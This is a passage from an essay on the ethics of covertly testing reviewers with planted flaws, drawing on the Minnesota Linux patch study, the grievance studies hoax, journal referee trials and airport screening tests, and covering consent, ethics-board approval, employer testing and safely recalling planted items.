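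One maintainer thought the sender of a faulty patch was a beginner and explained how to correct it. The advisory board said that wasting someone's effort to teach was especially hurtful. The random email account did not protect the maintainers for long, because other developers identified the email threads in April 2021. To their credit, the researchers got the participants' consent before publishing the details themselves.

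### Whether a hoax needs ethics approval

Portland State University reached the opposite conclusion to Minnesota's about a similar test. In December 2018 its review board decided that the grievance studies papers were research on human subjects, namely the journal editors. A vice-president then told Peter Boghossian, the only one of the three hoaxers with a university post, that working without an approved protocol was "a clear violation of the policies of your employer" (PSU Vanguard, *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*).

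A separate committee had called the dog park paper an unambiguous case of fabricated data. But by July 2019 the university had cleared Boghossian of fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, according to the conservative outlet TheBlaze. The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting 'grievance studies' hoaxes published* reports that the university upheld the finding on human subjects and, after he skipped the required training, barred him from human subjects research and sponsored research. OPB's *Longtime PSU instructor quits citing harassment, lack of free speech* (2021) describes the finding as "research misconduct", but the university's definition of that term covers only the three charges it cleared him of.

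His co-authors replied that telling people about an audit beforehand makes it invalid. The free speech organisation FIRE agreed in *‘Sokal Squared’ hoax paper prof facing discipline for not having research reviewed*, and assumed that a review board would have made the hoaxers warn the editors. FIRE compared the hoax to studies in which researchers send employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races. Wilson (2019) similarly compared it to tests in which people pose as tenants to detect housing discrimination.

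The hoaxers were right that asking for the editors' consent would have ruined the test, but they confused consent with board approval, which they could have sought without warning the editors. Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, wrote in Times Higher Education that most of the experts he had consulted thought the hoax needed approval, but that most boards would have granted it and waived consent. He considered the breach minor and inadvertent.

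Under the US federal rules on human-subjects research, known as the Common Rule, a board can waive consent if

- the study poses no more than minimal risk to its subjects,
- researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise,
- the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and
- the subjects learn the relevant facts afterwards, where appropriate. This is known as *debriefing*.

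The hoax clearly met the second condition. The first is more doubtful, because an editor whom the national press ridicules may suffer lasting damage to her reputation. A board could have reduced that risk by making the hoaxers withdraw each paper on acceptance and leave out the journals' names. Acceptance showed that a paper had passed review, so the hoaxers did not need to publish the paper.

These conditions apply only if a board thinks the study has human subjects. The federal definition, which University Affairs' *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval* cites in arguing for review, depends on whether researchers obtain information about a living person, for example by interacting with them. Wu and Lu said they were studying how Linux handles patches, and the hoaxers could have said the same about peer review. But anyone who records whether a particular maintainer or referee notices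 a flaw learns something about that person's judgement, so Portland State's reading seems better.

IEEE S&P didn't settle that question, but it criticised the Linux study for deceiving developers, failing to debrief them and risking bugs in critical software. It found that the study broke the principles of the Menlo Report, the American guidelines for ethical computing research. The conference also decided to set up its own ethics committee, which could reject papers even if a university board had approved them. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) still cites the case as one of the controversies that led security researchers to take more interest in ethics.

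### Permission from someone else

In their letter of withdrawal, Wu and Lu wrote that they should have had the community's leaders approve the study's goals and methods beforehand. Researchers in several of the referee experiments had this kind of permission from the journals' editors.

| Test | Who agreed beforehand | What the evaluators knew |
|---|---|---|
| Linux patches | Nobody in the Linux community | Nothing |
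| Grievance studies papers | Nobody at the journals | Nothing |
| Antibiotics manuscript | The journals' editors | A test manuscript might arrive during the year |
| *BMJ* training trial | The editors, and the authors of the altered papers | The papers were part of a study |
| Images of weapons at airports | The employer | False images appear, but not when |

The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers who experiment on developers to get each developer's explicit agreement after full disclosure. Permission from the kernel's leaders is not enough. Developers have consented only to receive patches sent in good faith. They could perhaps agree to receive a few faulty patches at unspecified times over the next year, though a strict reading of "full disclosure" would rule that out.

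IEEE S&P proposed an experiment on a simulated software project instead, and thought it would have had equal or greater scientific value. That is probably true of a study with three faulty patches. But people working on a simulated project know they are in a study, so researchers would still have to ask whether those participants check real patches as carefully.

General notice is a compromise, and there is little evidence on how much it distorts results. Godlee's *BMJ* experiment found no significant difference between informed and uninformed referees, but it could not reliably have detected a gap smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. At American airports, officers did better in tests run by local staff, whom they may have recognised. Knowing that a test is happening now probably distorts results more than knowing that tests happen.

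Lijo's model of checking suggests that the penalty for missing a plant also matters. Suppose an insurer announces that it will add 50 flawed letters to the next 5,000, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 3%. If missing a plant is as bad for a reviewer as missing a real error, the miss rate that is best for her falls from 42% to about 29%. If missing a plant has no consequences for her, the announcement gives her no reason to check harder. Real reviewers may not calculate like this, but a manager who wants to measure ordinary checking has good reason not to penalize missed plants.

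### An employer testing its own staff

The Common Rule usually wouldn't apply to the insurer, because it covers research meant to produce general knowledge, and the insurer only wants to know how well its own reviewers work. Working with academics who plan to publish the results could change that. Labour and data protection law may require an employer to tell staff how it monitors them.

Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about workplace phishing tests. One wrote that his workplace regularly sends staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, which he found annoying but hardly comparable to medical experiments without consent. Another answered that someone senior authorises such tests and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. The Linux maintainers had not agreed to any such terms.

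This reply shows that the employer has authority to run the test, but that is weaker than consent, because an employee who objects to the terms may have to find another job. She can still reasonably expect to know that the programme exists, how the company will use her results and, afterwards, which items were planted. If the company tells her about each plant immediately, as airports do, she may learn to recognise the next one. Waiting until the end of a round avoids this but leaves her deceived for longer.

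An employer can deal with the complaint about wasted time more easily than a researcher can, because it pays for that time. At four minutes a letter, 50 planted letters take each reviewer about three hours and 20 minutes. The manager should lower each reviewer's quota to match, or reviewers will make up the time by reading real letters faster.

Punishing individuals is harder to justify, partly because short tests are unreliable. Suppose the insurer gives each reviewer ten plants and disciplines anyone who misses four or more. A reviewer who catches 80% in the long run has a 12% chance of being disciplined. In a team of 50 equally good reviewers, about six would be disciplined through bad luck.

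Punishment may also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. A reviewer who realises she approved a wrong refund has less reason to tell her manager if the company disciplines people for missing plants. The manager needs such reports to learn which real errors get through and whether the plants resemble them.

Distrust can outlast the test. Kees Cook of the Linux advisory board warned that patches from the University of Minnesota would "continue to find a chilly reception" until the university had a proper internal review process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. That distrust affected people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Sören Auer's objection that the hidden text at NeurIPS presumes bad faith concerns the same kind of damage. An announced programme without penalties should cause less distrust, though neither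 case tested that.

### Stopping a planted item in time

Reviewers' consent does not protect a customer who receives the wrong refund. Testers therefore need a way to recall any planted submission that gets approved, and the Linux case shows how this can go wrong. After a maintainer accepted the patch that turned out to be correct, the researchers queried it. The maintainer told them it was fine, and it went into the kernel's code. Their safeguard depended partly on the judgement of the person they were testing, so querying a faulty patch might not have stopped it if he had failed to understand the problem.

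A safer design lets the tester control what happens after approval. The insurer could keep a list of planted letters where reviewers can't see it, and have its software hold those letters back before they reach the post room. Even a good system can fail in a large test. If 400 planted letters go into the queue and reviewers approve 20% of them, the software has to stop 80. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets out is 55%.

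The planted item should therefore be harmless even if the recall fails. A weapon projected into an X-ray image can't hurt anyone, because it isn't in the bag. The insurer could send its planted letters to invented customers at an address it controls. For AI-written code, the company could run the test on a separate copy that never reaches users, provided that reviewers can't tell it from the real code.

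Reviewers who catch a planted error can also cause damage if they raise an alarm and a colleague shuts down a working system. Someone with the authority to call off the response needs to know about the test and be on duty while it runs. The tester also has to remove the planted items from the company's records afterwards. If developers train the AI system on outputs that reviewers approved, a wrong refund that never reached a customer could still teach the system to make the same mistake.
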